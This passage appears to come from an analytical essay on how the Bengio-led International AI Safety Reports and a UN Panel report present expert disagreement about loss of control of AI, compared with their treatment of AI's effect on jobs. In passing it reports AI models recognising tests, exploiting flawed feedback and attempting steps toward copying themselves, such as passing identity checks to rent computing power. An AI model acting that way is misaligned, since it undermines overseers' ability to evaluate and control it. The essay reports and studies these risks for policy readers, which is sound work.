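| State of expert opinion | "Highly contentious" | "Varies greatly" | "Varies greatly" | Not mentioned |
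| Risk from current systems | "Negligible" | Not "meaningful" | Not "immediate" | Not mentioned |

The change from "low" to "modest" is puzzling because both words describe what a group of experts thought, and Bengio cited no survey in which those experts had changed their minds. He and his co-writers may only have wanted a word that didn't prejudge the matter. Since none of the four reports ties such words to probabilities, a reader can't tell whether or how far the estimate moved.

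The 2026 report reduces the three positions to two and no longer lists the experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group. The same description now covers Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and anyone who puts it at 1% but considers that worth attention. The minister would want to know which of these views an expert held.

The account of the extinction statement also changed. In 2024 Bengio and his co-writers noted that the signatories had not explicitly referred to loss of control. In 2025 they dropped that caveat and wrote that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign. Some signatories surely did have it in mind, but the statement doesn't mention it. The 2026 passage omits the statement.

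The definition also narrowed. In 2024 loss of control meant society could no longer "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if they were clearly causing harm. By 2026 it meant regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they stop exercising oversight, though they discussed some of this in a later section. A narrower event is less likely, so an expert could give a lower estimate in 2026 than in 2024 without changing her views.

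The UN Panel doesn't define loss of control in section 2.6, where it writes of losing control of "one or more AI agents". That wording might cover an agent that breaks into a company's network before its operator switches it off. Bengio and colleagues would not count this, since they distinguish such misbehaviour from the scenarios they have in mind. This may explain some of the difference in tone between the two bodies. The UN Panel could be right that the risk is growing fast if it means incidents like the break-in, but a minister who had read Bengio and colleagues' report first would think it meant the scenarios in that report.

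The 2026 edition is somewhat less balanced than the 2025 edition, though the cuts do not all favour one side. Bengio and colleagues kept the evidence that more capable systems are better at exploiting flawed feedback, but cut the evidence that human feedback had made systems better behaved. They also cut the mathematical models, which had been among the main arguments for worry. One smaller cut does make the report more alarming. In 2025 they reminded policymakers to allow for "the possibility that the risk will not materialise". The corresponding passage in 2026 describes a trade-off between the benefits of using AI widely and the danger of weak safeguards, but leaves out this reminder.

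### The same questions about jobs

Experts also disagree about how AI will affect jobs, but that debate is less charged because human survival isn't at stake. If the gaps in the passages on loss of control came from how charged that topic is, the passages on jobs should have fewer gaps.

| Question | May 2024 (4.3.1) | January 2025 (2.3.1) | February 2026 (2.3.1) | UN Panel, July 2026 (3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
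| Probability or range? | No | No | No | Yes, for productivity and output |
| How many hold each view? | Partly. "Many", "some" and "relatively fringe" | No | No | Partly. A median forecast, and where the forecasters differ |
| Reasons on both sides? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the dispute turns on? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would change the assessment? | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

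All four reports explain the disagreement well. The economists who worry expect AI to eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, lowering wages and employment. The others point out that automation has always created new work, often after a painful adjustment. More than 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether AI will become cheaper than people at nearly everything and whether new kinds of work will appear.

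They also described what observations would point to each outcome, which they did not do for loss of control. If AI agents learn within a few years to manage long and complex tasks across many fields, disruption will probably speed up. If systems stay narrow and firms adopt them slowly, the effects will be milder and workers will have more time to adapt. An official can watch for these developments and track the figures that Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and how wages change in each occupation.

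The two passages differ most in the UN Panel's report. Its members set out competing forecasts for jobs and the economy, explained why the forecasts diverge, and admitted that research doesn't yet support a clear conclusion. They did none of this for loss of control. The same 40 people wrote both passages in the same few months, so lack of time can't fully explain the difference.

The executive summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that economists disagree about the size of AI's effect on jobs, and gave a reason for each side. Their paragraph on loss of control does not mention disagreement. It states that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving, and that models increasingly recognise tests. An official who read only the summary would learn that experts disagree about jobs but not that they disagree about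 loss of control, which the detailed section states near the top.

Part of the difference has a more innocent explanation. Economists publish forecasts in comparable units, such as growth in output, and can check some of them against employment data within a year or two. Researchers on loss of control have nothing similar. This would explain the missing ranges, and perhaps the missing observations. It doesn't explain why the UN Panel doesn't mention the sceptics, because reporting that some experts find the scenarios implausible doesn't require data.

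The passages on jobs also contain an unexplained change, so the problem is not limited to catastrophic risk. In 2024 Bengio and his co-writers described scenarios of mass automation and a dramatic fall in demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists. In 2025 they dropped the label and wrote that "some economists" believed widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years. They called related claims controversial but gave no evidence that more economists had come to hold them.

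Giving more numbers also leads to more mistakes. The UN Panel's main text gives 1.2% a year as the median forecast of what AI will add to total factor productivity by 2030. A footnote gives the same 1.2% as all growth in total factor productivity, only part of which would come from AI. The period for the 60% new jobs figure starts in 1940 in section 3.3 but in 1945 in the executive summary. An economist outside the Panel might have caught both mistakes in review.

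The members also explain why small effects today don't rule out large ones later. Productivity rises only after firms reorganise their work and train their staff, as factories did when electricity arrived. This explanation is sensible, but it makes the optimistic forecast hard to refute. If weak growth in 2026 fits both a modest effect and a delayed boom, the minister needs to know by what year continued weak growth would no longer be consistent with a boom.

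### Too much alarm or too little

Readers can check Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about the tone of the interim report, and the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the UN Panel foregrounds catastrophic risk. If emphasis is measured by space, the passages on loss of control don't support the second complaint. The UN Panel's main paragraph on loss of control is shorter than its box on how AI mistranslates medical terms in Tigrinya. None of the seven domains listed on the Panel's web page mentions the risk in its title.

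The subject takes up more room in Bengio's reports but does not dominate the pages on risks. It filled 3 of those 27 pages in 2024 (about 11%), 10 of 96 in 2025 (about 10%) and 8 of 52 in 2026 (about 15%). The share rose in 2026 because that edition covered fewer subjects, even though the section got shorter.

Tucker and colleagues have a better case against the UN Panel if emphasis means certainty. The Panel presented only one perspective on loss of control, leaving out the view of sceptics like LeCun. It also ended section 2.6 by writing that agentic AI "demands action", which fits poorly with its mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

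The charge is much weaker against Bengio's three editions. In each one, the key points that open the section include the view that loss of control is implausible, so that a busy official will see it. Bengio and his co-writers also make clear that the evidence comes mostly from laboratories and that today's systems can't cause these scenarios. They define capabilities such as deception by what a system does, and in 2025 and 2026 they added that such terms imply nothing about consciousness. Bengio is far more worried than LeCun, but a reader would have trouble guessing this from the 2025 text.

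Someone who expects the worst could instead complain that the reports understate the danger. They could cite the disappearance of the experts who think loss of control likely, and the reassurance about current systems, which goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The chart beside this passage shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both had successors by then, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which the same edition lists among its examples of current systems.

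They made a similar claim about long tasks. They wrote that agents lacked the capacity for the sustained independent work that loss of control would require, then noted that the length of the tasks agents could handle had doubled every seven months. Both statements were reasonable at the time. But an official who relied on the first statement a year later, after nearly two more doublings, would have been using a description of systems that few people still used. She could have recognized this if each reassurance had included a date and the names of the models tested.

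The UN Panel's members therefore made the danger look more settled than it is, while Bengio and colleagues gave too little warning of how soon their reassurances would become outdated. Neither fault shows that the writers were wrong about the risk itself, and writers who answer all five questions could still misjudge it.

Readers also can't tell from the published text what the experts privately think. If all 40 members of the UN Panel take loss of control seriously, leaving out the sceptics represents the Panel accurately but misrepresents the field. If ten of them have doubts, it misrepresents both. The same problem applies to the 2026 edition, whose writers included Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly. The text would look the same whether he was satisfied with the single sentence on the sceptics' reasons or had argued for a page and lost.
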